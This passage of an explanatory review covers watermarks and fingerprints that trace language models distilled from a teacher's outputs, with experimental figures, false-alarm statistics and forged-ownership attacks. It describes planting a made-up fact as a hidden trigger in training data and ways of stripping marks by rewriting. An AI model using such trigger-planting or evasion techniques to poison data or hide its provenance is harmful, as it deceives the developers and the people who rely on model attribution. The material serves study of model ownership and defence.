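The strong setting in the training comparison, with λ at 256, reduced the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 52%. Savani and colleagues report about 90% for the same teacher without any marking. They allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 512 in the fingerprinting experiments, so some of the gap may come from answers that were cut off. The fingerprint probably caused most of it, since accuracy fell from about 80% with λ at 64 to about 40% with λ at 384. At the strongest setting, the teacher added 25 roses, 40 tulips and 35 daisies and got 105 flowers instead of 100.

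No company could sell a model that had lost a third or more of its accuracy, so the researchers suggest marking only the answers to customers whom the owner suspects of copying. A copier could then end up with a mixture of marked and unmarked text, for instance if some of its accounts escaped suspicion. In tests with such mixtures, both methods became weaker as the marked share fell. The fingerprint remained stronger at most shares, but at the lowest ones neither method left much to detect.

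A weaker mark might be enough if the student trains on more answers. The students in these experiments trained on fewer than 10,000 answers each. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, that collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A student trained on that much text would see many pairs of tokens repeatedly. The results for three passes suggest that repetition strengthens the preference, but nobody has yet shown that it would make up for a smaller λ.

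### From one secret image to thousands of small leanings

Mazeika and colleagues tested their image watermark with full access to the copied model. The fingerprint, however, worked on students whose weights the owner never used, including students from another model family that split text into tokens differently. It also has a p-value and a measured false-alarm rate. These results make it more plausible that an owner can steer an unknown copy towards a chosen behaviour by altering many ordinary outputs.

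Unlike the image watermark, which has to make the copy call one particular cat a ship, the fingerprint never has to overturn a prediction. A student that picks green tokens 52% of the time instead of 50% may give no single answer that looks wrong, and the owner can make up for the weak preference by testing more texts. The copier also has no secret input to find and block. But the copier could have another model reword the teacher's answers before training on them, which would replace many of the marked word choices. The fingerprinting experiments did not test this.

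These results are also weaker evidence for gradient redirection than the shared formula suggests. After the approximation, the fingerprint no longer calculates gradients. It favours green tokens to which the proxy assigns high probability, and this might work better than the plain watermark simply because avoiding unlikely words harms the text less. The proxy does seem to matter somewhat, since a strong fingerprint hardly reduced the student's accuracy when the student and the proxy were the same model. Replacing the proxy's probabilities in the formula with the teacher's would show how much of the benefit comes from predicting what the student will learn.

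## Other watermarks that pass from a language model to its students

A watermark designed only to identify machine-written text can also mark models trained on that text. In 2024, Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed this for language models and called it radioactivity. The term comes from earlier research on images, in which faint marks in a dataset left a measurable trace in the classifiers trained on it. Antidistillation fingerprinting is one way to strengthen the effect.

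When a suspect model returns only text, the 2024 test counts the favoured tokens in its answers. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that make this test work. The owner scores a token only if the tokens just before it also occur in a collection of the teacher's watermarked text, because a student learns nothing about other sequences. The owner also scores each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once, so a repeated phrase does not count as new evidence.

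### A watermark that leaves the probabilities alone

A watermark with red and green lists makes some tokens more likely than the model intended. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, avoid this by building on an older method called Gumbel-max, which uses the secret key in place of chance. Before each token, the software combines the key with the last few tokens and computes a number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If p is the model's probability for a token, the software picks the token with the highest value of

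R^(1/p)

Suppose again that the text so far is "The shop" and four tokens can follow:

| Token | Probability p | Number from the key, R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sold | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| had | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| made | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| shipped | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The software writes "had". A different key would give different numbers and perhaps a different word, but across all possible keys the software chooses "had" exactly 30% of the time. Researchers therefore call the method distortion-free. To detect the watermark, the owner recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while "had" scores 2.3 here.

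A student can still learn the watermark because the owner keeps using the same key. If the numbers depend on the last two tokens, "had" gets 0.90 every time the teacher writes "The shop". The teacher then writes "had" next much more often than it would without the watermark, and a student trained on its answers will learn to do the same.

Gumbel-max also makes the teacher give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, and it can make the teacher repeat itself in a loop. TextSeal reduces both problems by using two keys and choosing between them at random for each token. Its detector combines the scores under both keys and gives more weight to tokens for which there were several plausible options. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality.

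### Looking for the watermark in training steps

An overlapping team at Meta used TextSeal as the main watermark in *Watermark Basins*. They trained the same model twice, once on marked answers and once on unmarked ones, then removed the part of the first model's weight changes that ran in the same direction as the second's. They attribute the remaining direction to the watermark. Moving the marked student's weights slightly along this direction erased the signal, while much larger moves in the direction of the task left it detectable.

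An owner can't see a suspect's weights, so Chang and colleagues look for the same direction in its text:

1. The owner takes a small unmarked model as a probe. For any text, it can compute the training step that would make the probe more likely to write that text.
2. It averages these steps over the suspect's answers to about 1,900 prompts.
3. It has the teacher answer 512 other prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used to mark answers for customers. It averages the steps for each key.
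4. It removes 100 directions in which unmarked models commonly differ, because the steps otherwise mostly reflect the subject and the format of the answers.
5. It calculates the cosine between the suspect's average step and the average step for each key, and ranks the keys.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

*p* is 0.001 if the real key beats every decoy, and 0.01 if nine decoys match or beat it. Gradient redirection also compares the directions of training steps, but to insert a watermark.

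Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each of three versions of the watermark. The students started from 24 existing models, with 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, and learned from 1,900 solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the share of students that each test detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens that determine the numbers | Counting favoured tokens | Comparing training steps |
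|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

Both tests get weaker as the number of preceding tokens grows, since a particular sequence of three tokens recurs less often than a single token. The step comparison mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics. Counting tokens worked better for some of these students. With one preceding token, it detected 88% of the students based on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 7% for the step comparison.

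The test falsely flagged none of 50 students trained on unmarked answers from the same teacher. But the false-alarm rate depends on the key. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of text samples from unmarked models, and the worst of 1,000 keys flagged 23% to 26%. With only 129 samples, some keys would have a high rate by chance, but rarely above about 13.5%. An owner uses the same key in every case it brings, so it should test that key on unmarked models first.

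Other changes had very different effects. These figures are for the hardest version, with three preceding tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Change | Students detected by comparing steps |
|---|---|
| None | 95–100% |
| Compressing the student to 8 bits per weight | 99% |
| Further training by trial and reward | 93–100% |
| Light rewriting of the teacher's answers | 70% |
| Training far fewer added weights (LoRA rank 16 instead of 512) | 16% |
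| Testing with programming prompts instead of mathematics | 4% |
| Further training on unmarked answers about code and science | 1% |
| Marking only a tenth of the training answers | About 1%, the chance level |
| Moderate or heavy rewriting of the teacher's answers | 0% |

Students trained on the rewritten answers solved more than 77% of school arithmetic problems, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the original answers.

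Chang and colleagues argue that after further training on unmarked text, a student's weights still contain the watermark even though its answers no longer show it. Their main evidence is that a test requiring the student's weights and the exact answers it was trained on still detected most students. But they concede in the appendix that this shows the student memorized those answers, not that the watermark survived. On new prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

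### A secret question in the teacher's reasoning

An owner can plant a made-up fact instead of a preference for certain words. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the teacher solves a problem as usual, and a second language model then rewrites the solution to include a statement such as "x137 = 666", keeping the logic and final answer. The owner does this for a tenth of all solutions. A student trained on the full set learns to complete "x137 =" with "666", so the owner can test a suspect model by giving it "x137 =" to complete.

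Of the watermarks for language models, this one is most similar to the watermark pair in the 2022 image experiments. The owner in those experiments kept the photograph secret, but here the owner includes both the question and the answer in its solutions. The copier therefore has the pair in its training data, as with DAWN's false answers. Honest customers also receive the pair, and anyone who notices the odd statement can publish it.

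Ma and colleagues compared their method with four others, using students trained on solutions to school arithmetic problems. The table shows how often each test detected the watermark with 20 queries, and how often it wrongly flagged a model that had not learned from the teacher. Without a watermark, the teacher was 88.8% accurate.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | False alarms |
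|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted statement, with rewriting | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Planted statement, inserted without rewriting the solution | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Red and green lists | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0–1% |
| Periodic signal in the word probabilities | 69.0% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 7–16% |
| Preferred synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

With only five queries, the rewriting method still detected the other two students at least 98% of the time, but it detected Llama-3.2-3B 55% of the time.

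The red and green lists may have failed, despite the findings of the research on radioactivity, because twenty answers of at most about 1,000 tokens each are very little text for detecting a weak preference. Chang and colleagues scored around a million tokens per suspect. The Qwen student may have shown the watermark because it belongs to the same family as the teacher and divides text into tokens in a similar way. When the tokenisers differ, Chang and colleagues divide the suspect's text again with the teacher's. In their experiments, counting tokens detected more of the students based on Llama-3.1-8B than of those based on Qwen models of similar size.

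The synonym watermark failed in the opposite way, by flagging nearly everything. Its test assumes that unmarked text uses each of three interchangeable words a third of the time, but ordinary writing almost certainly favours some of them over others. With more text, the test is more likely to mistake that preference for a watermark, which would explain why false alarms rose from 76–80% with five queries to 99–100% with twenty.

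A planted statement also needs much less marked text than a word preference. Including the statement in a tenth of the solutions was enough, but the step comparison did not detect TextSeal when only a tenth of the answers carried it. Every marked solution gives the student the same fact to learn, while TextSeal's signal is spread over thousands of token sequences that the student must learn separately.

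Each of the low false-alarm rates measures how often one unmarked model gave the secret answer over 100 rounds of questions, so it does not show how the rate varies across unrelated models. This hardly matters for "x137 = 666", but Ma and colleagues also tried a statement that made the student answer "Yes" when asked whether it had learned from watermarked outputs, and an unmarked model might well give the same answer. This version was also unreliable in the Llama-3.2-3B student.

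Ma and colleagues tested three ways of processing the solutions before or during training. The watermark remained detectable under all three, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect. All three also made the students worse at arithmetic, and the researchers conclude that removing much of the watermark would ruin the students' reasoning. But their paraphrasing tool dates from 2021 and tended to break up the structure of the solutions. Chang and colleagues used a newer language model for rewriting, and their students became more accurate than before, so the trade-off may result from the tool.

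### Habits of conversation

Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, use the teacher's style of answering as the watermark. The owner adds hidden instructions to the teacher's prompt that make it end its answers with a question about the customer's situation. In a first test, a student trained on such answers ended 450 of 452 responses with a question mark, compared with 23 for a student trained on ordinary answers.

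The main experiment used one large Llama teacher and 63 students of about a billion weights each, from three model families. It tested three habits in the teacher, which were asking a question in every answer, asking one in about a fifth of its answers, and using advisory phrases such as "In practice, this works best when" in that same fifth. Another language model judged whether each response showed the habit, and the table shows how many did.

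| Habit in the training data | Teacher | Gemma student | OLMo student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in every answer | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Question in a fifth of answers | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Advisory phrase in a fifth of answers | Not directly comparable | 11.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

Students trained on ordinary answers asked such questions in 0% to 1.7% of responses. Marked students used the advisory phrases four to eight times as often as unmarked students. Yang and colleagues can't fully explain why the OLMo student asked questions more often than its teacher.

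The students were trained with LoRA at the same rank at which the step comparison detected only 16% of TextSeal's students. A single habit probably takes much less capacity to learn than thousands of separate word preferences.

The weakness is that the habit is not secret and many chatbots already have it. The researchers chose students without any assistant training because such training might have taught them to ask questions. A real suspect would usually be a finished assistant, so the low rates in unmarked students are little guide to how often the test would wrongly flag an innocent product. The experiments did not measure that rate. An owner could choose a rarer habit, but customers might find it strange. In a study with 20 people, the marked versions scored within about 0.2 points of the ordinary teacher on a five-point scale.

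When the customers' prompts were reworded, the teacher included its question in 60.4% of answers instead of 90.9%. Gemma students trained on these answers did so in 34% to 58% of responses, depending on the training run. Yang and colleagues did not test rewriting the answers themselves, which had defeated the step comparison.

### Scores without any text

Developers often use language models to grade answers, and a copier can train another model on those grades instead of on the model's prose. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied several such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected each judge's scores for single answers, inferred from the scores which of two answers it would choose and how it would rank several, and trained a small model on all three tasks.

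Sun and colleagues report that their method withstood ownership tracing, a group of defences that includes watermarks. The design suggests that this is because a single number can carry almost nothing of a watermark in a judge's wording. In one version, the student also trained on the judge's explanations of its scores, but a separate model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the explanations for the comparisons and rankings. Much of the student's training text therefore did not come from the judge.

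An owner who sells scores can put the watermark in the scores. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student writes several answers to a problem, receives a score from 0 to 100 for each, and trains itself to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. It never sees the teacher's text. The owner chooses four features of an answer, each with two possible forms, and secretly registers a preferred form for each. Some features are superficial, such as whether the answer uses single or double quotation marks, or whether "Therefore" or "So" comes before a conclusion. Others concern the method, such as whether the answer solves a programming problem from the top down or bottom up.

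Each problem tests one feature. If *r* is the score an answer deserves, the evaluator returns

- *r* + 5 if the answer has the preferred form,
- *r* − 5 if it has the other form,
- *r* if neither form is recognisable or *r* is below 60.

The adjusted score always stays between 0 and 100. If two solutions are each worth 80 points, the one in the preferred form would get 85 and the other 75, so the student gradually learns that form. A solution that is more than 10 points better than another always still scores higher after the adjustment. The evaluator is a language model that is instructed to make this adjustment.

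With one feature at a time, the preferred form was 6 to 65 percentage points more common in students' correct answers than in those of students trained on unaltered scores. With all four features together, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairs of students and evaluators. Accuracy changed little and usually rose slightly.

To test a suspect, the owner counts the correct answers that have the preferred form, subtracts those with the other form, and divides by the number of prompts. The owner then compares the result with those of 100 reference models from the same family that never received the marked scores. All eight marked students had higher results than every reference model, which gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/101. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

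Four features with two forms each allow only 16 combinations, so an independently trained model could easily share the owner's preferences. The test therefore depends on how strong those preferences are in the suspect model compared with reference models, so the choice of references matters. A developer whose training data happened to favour bottom-up programming might produce a model unlike any of them.

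Ordinary further training weakened the superficial features but hardly affected preferences for solution methods. Training aimed at the watermark reduced those preferences from an average of 15.4 points to 7.2 when it used balanced examples, and to 1.8 when it rewarded the opposite forms. Li and colleagues therefore describe their watermark as removable.

### SynthID-Text and the watermark in Claude

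Sander and colleagues note that Google's Gemini marks its text with SynthID-Text. Like Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text uses a secret key to influence which token the software draws, without changing each token's overall probability. The software chooses the next token through a knockout tournament between possible tokens, using numbers computed from the key and the preceding tokens to determine which ones win each round.

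In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would also watermark their text. Li and colleagues identify the method as a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark is meant for estimating how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text, and the company is adding it because of the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it promises to mark content from the first day for models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies wherever Claude is available.

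Watermarks of this kind can pass to students. Chang and colleagues replaced TextSeal with SynthID-Text and trained 50 students for each version. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected these shares:

| Preceding tokens that determine the numbers | Counting favoured tokens | Comparing training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 96% |

These students learned from a much smaller teacher than Claude, and Chang and colleagues did not test Claude's own watermark. A company that already watermarks its text could still run the step comparison without changing what customers receive. It would first have to generate answers under the decoy keys, which took about 450 hours on one graphics processor in the experiments. Checking each suspect model would then take about 1.6 hours.

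The copier's training data may be a greater obstacle than the cost. All the text in the SynthID-Text experiment came from one marked teacher, whereas a developer who mixed Claude's answers with human writing and the outputs of other models would dilute the watermark. With TextSeal, the step comparison detected more than 90% of students when at least three-quarters of their training answers were marked, but did no better than chance when a tenth or fewer were.

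## When a watermark match shows that a model was copied

A suspect model can give the owner's secret answer without having learned anything from the owner. The match may be luck, a mistake that many models make, or the work of a dishonest accuser. An owner has to rule out all three before a match counts as evidence of copying.

### The odds of a lucky match

A random guess among ten classes matches a single watermark pair one time in ten, so an owner who tested ten unrelated rival models with one pair each would, on average, wrongly identify one as a copy.

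A larger trigger set makes luck far less likely, even if the owner lets the suspect miss many of the pairs. Szyller and colleagues calculate the odds for DAWN, which plants false answers among a copier's queries. If the trigger set has |T| pairs, the model has *m* classes and the owner tolerates a share *e* of misses, a guessing model passes with probability

P = Σ C(|T|, i) × ((m − 1)/m)^i × (1/m)^(|T| − i), summed from i = 0 to e|T|, rounded down

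Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. C(|T|, i) is the number of ways to choose which pairs the model misses, and the product of the other two factors is the probability of each way.

With 50 pairs, ten classes and a tolerance of one half, the suspect needs at least 25 matches, whereas guessing would produce about five. There are about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ ways to match exactly 25 pairs, and each has a probability of 0.9²⁵ × 0.1²⁵, or 7.2 × 10⁻²⁷. Multiplying the two gives 9.1 × 10⁻¹³, and adding the terms for 26 or more matches brings the total to about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

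With more classes, the owner can tolerate more misses. In an example from Szyller and colleagues, the model has 256 classes, the trigger set has 70 pairs, and the suspect model may miss 80% of them. Fourteen matches are then enough to identify a copy. The probability of getting 14 or more by guessing is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, below their target of 2⁻⁶⁴.

Jia and colleagues set a much lower standard for entangled watermarks. The stolen copies in their tests kept more than 38% of the watermarks on average, which let the owner claim with 95% confidence that a model was copied after fewer than 100 queries. At that confidence level, an owner who tested 100 models that were not copied could expect about five false alarms.

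### Innocent models share mistakes

The formula assumes that a model that isn't a copy outputs every class equally often and that its outputs for different secret inputs are independent. Szyller and colleagues assume equal odds "for simplicity", but real models don't pick classes at random.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, measured how often innocent models matched trigger sets of 100 inputs. They also tested copies, which started from the original's own weights and trained further on its answers. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

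| Method | Highest match rate among innocent models | Lowest match rate among copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger set (Adi and colleagues) | 10.0% | 48.0% |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8% | 64.0% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 76.0% |
| Fingerprint | 28.0% | 87.0% |

A fingerprint requires no change to the original model. The owner searches for slightly altered images that the original and its copies misclassify in the same way, but that other models should classify differently.

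The formula is too pessimistic for DAWN, because DAWN's false answers are for ordinary images and an innocent model matches one only by making exactly the same error. A model that is 90% accurate and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would match about 1.1% of the time, close to the measured 1.0%.

For the fingerprint, the formula greatly underestimates how often an unrelated model will match, because the altered images tend to cause different models to make the same mistake. If the probability of each match is 28% instead of 10%, the chance of at least 25 matches in 50 rises from one in a trillion to about one in 1,200.

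Matches can also be correlated. With entangled watermarks and T2S, the secret inputs share a pattern and a class. A model that wasn't copied but happens to assign the pattern to that class could match nearly all of them, so in the worst case, 50 such inputs are no better evidence than one.

An owner can avoid both assumptions by calibrating the test on innocent models, which never trained on the outputs of the owner's model. The owner gives them the same secret inputs, counts each model's matches and ranks the suspect among them. If there are 99 innocent models and the suspect has more matches than any of them, the p-value is 0.01. This is much larger than one in a trillion, but it reflects the mistakes that models actually make. The innocent models should resemble the suspect in accuracy and design, and some should use the same public data or start from the same public weights, since these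 are likely sources of shared mistakes.

The owner or a judge must then decide how many matches are enough. A threshold at the highest score among innocent models catches nearly every copy, but an unusual innocent model could exceed it. With a threshold at the lowest score among known copies, a copier could escape by weakening the watermark slightly. Liu and colleagues prefer the midpoint between these two scores, which is 29.0% for the ordinary trigger set, 32.9% for entangled watermarks and 38.5% for DAWN. Even the midpoint would miss some real copies. In Jia and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, copies with an entangled watermark gave the chosen class only 18.7 percentage points more often than unmarked models did.

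### What a raised probability would need

In the 2022 experiment, Mazeika and colleagues compared a copy's probability for the secret image with the same model's probabilities for random images. A difference between them could come from the watermark or from a peculiarity of the secret image, and this comparison cannot show which.

The owner needs to compare different models on the same secret image. Suppose the suspect model gives a secret cat photograph a probability of 0.3 for "ship", while random images average 0.1. If the cat is sitting by a harbour, 19 out of 99 models that weren't copied might also give "ship" at least 0.3. The p-value would then be 20/100, or 0.2, which is too high to be good evidence of copying.

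The test would be stronger if the owner chose the classes at random. For each secret image, the owner would draw one of the nine wrong classes before altering any answers. A model that was not copied might strongly favour one wrong class for that image, but the draw has only a one-in-nine chance of picking it. With 20 images and separate draws, the drawn class should match the wrong class that such a model favours about twice. The probability of ten or more matches is about one in 54,000. This holds however many mistakes the model shares with others, because the randomness comes from the draw.

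Gradient redirection suits this test because it can start from any image and any class. The suspect's service would have to return probabilities, or at least its top two classes. The owner would also have to plant around 20 pairs in one copy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues planted one pair.

### Accusers who choose their own evidence

The calculation also depends on the owner choosing the pairs honestly and in advance. Someone who can query a rival's model can easily invent a watermark afterwards. For example, a model with 90% accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 test images. The accuser can pick 50 of those misclassified images and present the model's wrong answers as secret watermark labels. The model will match all 50 labels, and the probability of doing so by chance is one in 10⁵⁰ under the binomial formula.

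Szyller and colleagues recognised this danger and designed a registration procedure for DAWN. The owner publishes a cryptographic hash of its model on a public board with reliable timestamps, such as a blockchain. The owner later adds a hash of each customer's watermark, linked to the model. A hash hides the contents, but anyone with the original can use it to check that nothing has changed.

When the owner suspects a copy, it gives its model and the relevant watermark to a trusted judge, which could be a program running in a secure part of a processor. The judge does the following:

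1. It hashes the watermark and finds the matching entry on the board.
2. It hashes the owner's model and checks that the entry refers to that model.
3. It checks that the owner registered the model before the watermark.
4. It sends the secret inputs to the suspect's service and checks that the share of misses is below the limit.
5. It runs the same inputs through the owner's model and checks that the model's true answers differ from the false ones.

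The claim fails if any check fails. Even if all succeed, the suspect's maker can contest the verdict by submitting its own model to the judge. The judge confirms that this model gives the same answers as the public service on the secret inputs, then looks up its registration date. The model with the earlier date counts as the original.

This procedure stops a newcomer from claiming an older model, but a developer who never registered a model has no way to contest a verdict. The rules also compare the dates of the two models without requiring the watermark to be older than the suspect model. An accuser with an old registered model could therefore wait for a rival model to appear, collect its mistakes and register them as a watermark.

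Liu and colleagues close the second gap in their version of the procedure by requiring the accuser's whole claim, including the secret inputs, to have an earlier timestamp than the suspect's model. They also have the judge check that DAWN's false answers follow from the accuser's secret key. But they show that an accuser can still cheat by preparing evidence against models that don't exist yet.

The attack relies on adversarial examples, because an image that fools one network often fools others in the same way. To attack DAWN, the accuser proceeds as follows:

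1. It trains its own model, along with several others, on data like the data that rivals will probably use.
2. It takes an ordinary image and calculates the false answer that its secret key prescribes.
3. It alters the image slightly until its models give that answer.
4. It registers the altered images and the false answers, and waits for a rival to publish a model.

The key makes the false answer random, but the accuser learns that answer before changing the image. DAWN hashes a coarse summary of each image, and more than 88% of the altered images kept the same summary. The accuser can discard those whose summary changed and then say that the remaining images came from a customer. The judge cannot check that claim.

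The table shows how often innocent models matched the forged evidence, with the midpoint threshold in parentheses. The accuser and the suspect used different training data and, on the two image tasks, different network designs.

| Innocent suspect | Ordinary trigger set | Entangled watermark | DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% (29.0%) | 69.3% (32.9%) | 69.3% (38.5%) |
| Classifier of ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% (23.5%) | 87.6% (37.5%) | 87.6% (42.5%) |
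| Amazon's face-analysis service | 68.4% (42.4%) | 68.0% (2.9%) | 68.0% (26.0%) |

Every false claim in the table succeeded at this threshold. The Amazon claim succeeded even though Liu and colleagues knew nothing about the model's design or training data, but its task had only two classes, which makes a match easier. Against CIFAR-10, the forged DAWN evidence would have failed a threshold of 76.0%, the lowest score among real copies, but would have passed Szyller and colleagues' own threshold of 50%.

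The attack also takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, training ten extra models took about three hours on one graphics processor, and altering the images took another 14 minutes. An accuser could even use a model with 75.0% accuracy to claim a suspect's model with 86.3% accuracy.

The judge's fifth check would catch the simplest form of the attack on DAWN, because the accuser's own model also gives the false answers. But Liu and colleagues point out that the accuser can train its model to classify the altered images correctly before registering it.

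### How a judge could detect or prevent forged evidence

A judge could train several models independently of the accuser's, run the accuser's inputs through them, and reject the claim if the test flags those models too. This is calibration again, but the judge controls it because a dishonest accuser would choose independent models that the test doesn't flag. An accuser who brings repeated claims might learn to evade the judge's models, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting claims or charging for them.

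The judge could also choose the secret inputs. This works for a watermark that the owner trains into the original model, although the owner must involve the judge every time it releases a model. It does not work for DAWN, because DAWN's secret inputs come from customers. It would suit gradient redirection well, since a judge could draw the photograph and the class before the owner altered any answers. HoneypotNet would be harder to defend in front of a judge, because the owner searches for a patch to which networks are already vulnerable, much as a dishonest accuser would.

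Developers can try to protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. A match rate of 32.5% still exceeds the midpoint threshold for ordinary trigger sets.

False claims of copying can even use images that models classify correctly. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked fingerprints that compare the outputs of two models on test images. They altered the images so that any competent model would classify them correctly and with high confidence. In one test on photographs of dogs, this reduced the measured distance between unrelated models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. Models that were derived from the accuser's averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models now measured closer to the accuser's model than the real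 copies did.

To prevent false claims, Shao and colleagues fix a target signature, a list of values that are each 1 or −1. The owner adjusts the test images until their model's outputs produce the signature, and the judge checks whether the suspect model's outputs produce it too. An accuser can no longer succeed by choosing easy images that both models classify correctly. In their experiments, the method blocked every false claim, recognised every reused model and flagged no innocent ones.

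### What CREDIT certifies

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certified test for extracted models, with mathematical limits on both false alarms and missed copies. The owner compares the embeddings of their own model and the suspect model, which are the lists of numbers that a hidden layer computes for each input, instead of checking for secret answers.

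The owner first adds random noise to its own model's embeddings. It then estimates the mutual information between these and the suspect's embeddings on a set of test images. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. The suspect counts as a copy if the estimate exceeds

τ = β[1 − ρ exp(−Qβ / (η d |V|))]

Here β is the maximum mutual information the noise allows, *Q* is the number of queries the copier may have made, *d* is the length of the embeddings and |V| is the number of test images. The constants ρ and η lie between 0 and 1. A larger *Q* raises the threshold, because a copy trained on more answers should resemble the original more closely.

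On CIFAR-10, CREDIT separated copies from innocent models perfectly for four network designs. With the earlier watermarks and fingerprints that Shen and colleagues tested, a randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen innocent model only 41% to 80% of the time.

The certificate is much weaker than these results. For *n* test images, it limits the probability of a false alarm to

exp(−2nτ² / C²), where C = 2(2k + 1) ln n

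and *k* is a setting of the estimator. Shen and colleagues used 1,000 test images, and the lowest *k* they tried was 3. In one of their tests, a copy scored 2.29, so the threshold had to be lower than that to catch it. Even at 2.29, the formula gives 0.33. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the test will accuse at most about one innocent model in three. A threshold that high also leaves no guarantee that the test will catch the copy.

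The proof also assumes that innocent models score below the threshold on average, which is the assumption an accused developer would most want to dispute. The formula above treats their average as zero. Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one trained from scratch on unrelated data, and in one test such models scored only 0.04 to 0.05. But a real rival is likely to have trained for the same task on similar data. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of images. Their embeddings both reveal the class, so they must share at least about 1.75 units of mutual information, even if neither developer has seen the other's model. The theorem does not show that such a rival would score below the threshold.

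CREDIT also requires the suspect model's embeddings. An owner who can only query the model for answers would need its maker's cooperation, or a judge with the power to demand the model.

### Who collected the outputs, and was it lawful?

If the test is sound, a strong match supports the conclusion that the suspect model learned from marked outputs. It takes further evidence to show that the model's maker collected those outputs from the owner, or that collecting them was unlawful.

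A model's outputs can reach another developer indirectly. A customer might publish the model's answers, and a developer might download them without knowing that they carry a watermark. A developer might also train on the outputs of somebody else's copy. T2S's watermark survives a second round of copying, so the second copier's model would match as strongly as the first's, even if the second copier had never contacted the owner.

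Chang and colleagues note that a low p-value in their test for language models shows that the suspect trained on text the teacher produced under the secret key, but not how that text got into its training data. The test works only if a large share of the training answers is marked, so a few stray passages from the internet are unlikely to explain a clear result. A public dataset made up entirely of the teacher's answers would explain it as well as secret copying would.

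Watermarks that differ between customers can narrow the search for whoever copied a model. With DAWN, a match points to the account that received the false answers, but the account holder may have resold or published those answers. Chang and colleagues note that copiers spread their queries over many accounts and buy access through resellers. Claude's text watermark cannot identify even an account, and Anthropic states that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a conversation.

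Whether the collection was unlawful depends on the contract, how the copier gained access and the country's law. A customer who breaks a provider's terms may be in a different legal position from a developer who never agreed to them and downloads a public dataset. Shao and colleagues note that there are no mature legal provisions for the role of a technical judge. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't determine who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

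These distinctions matter in the dispute between the United States and China over distillation. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). A watermark cannot settle whether the practice is legitimate. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

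The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. According to Reuters, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A watermark test would not settle this either, because a low p-value shows that a student model learned from marked text but does not measure how much of its ability came from that text.

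Watermarks do not appear to have played a part in the public accusations so far. For example, Anthropic disclosed a campaign involving 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which is evidence from account activity. Such evidence can help show who collected the answers, but it does not prove that a particular model was trained on them. A watermark could provide that proof. Claude's text watermark cannot have been part of Anthropic's evidence, because Anthropic published its report on distillation attacks by late February 2026, almost six months before it announced the watermark.

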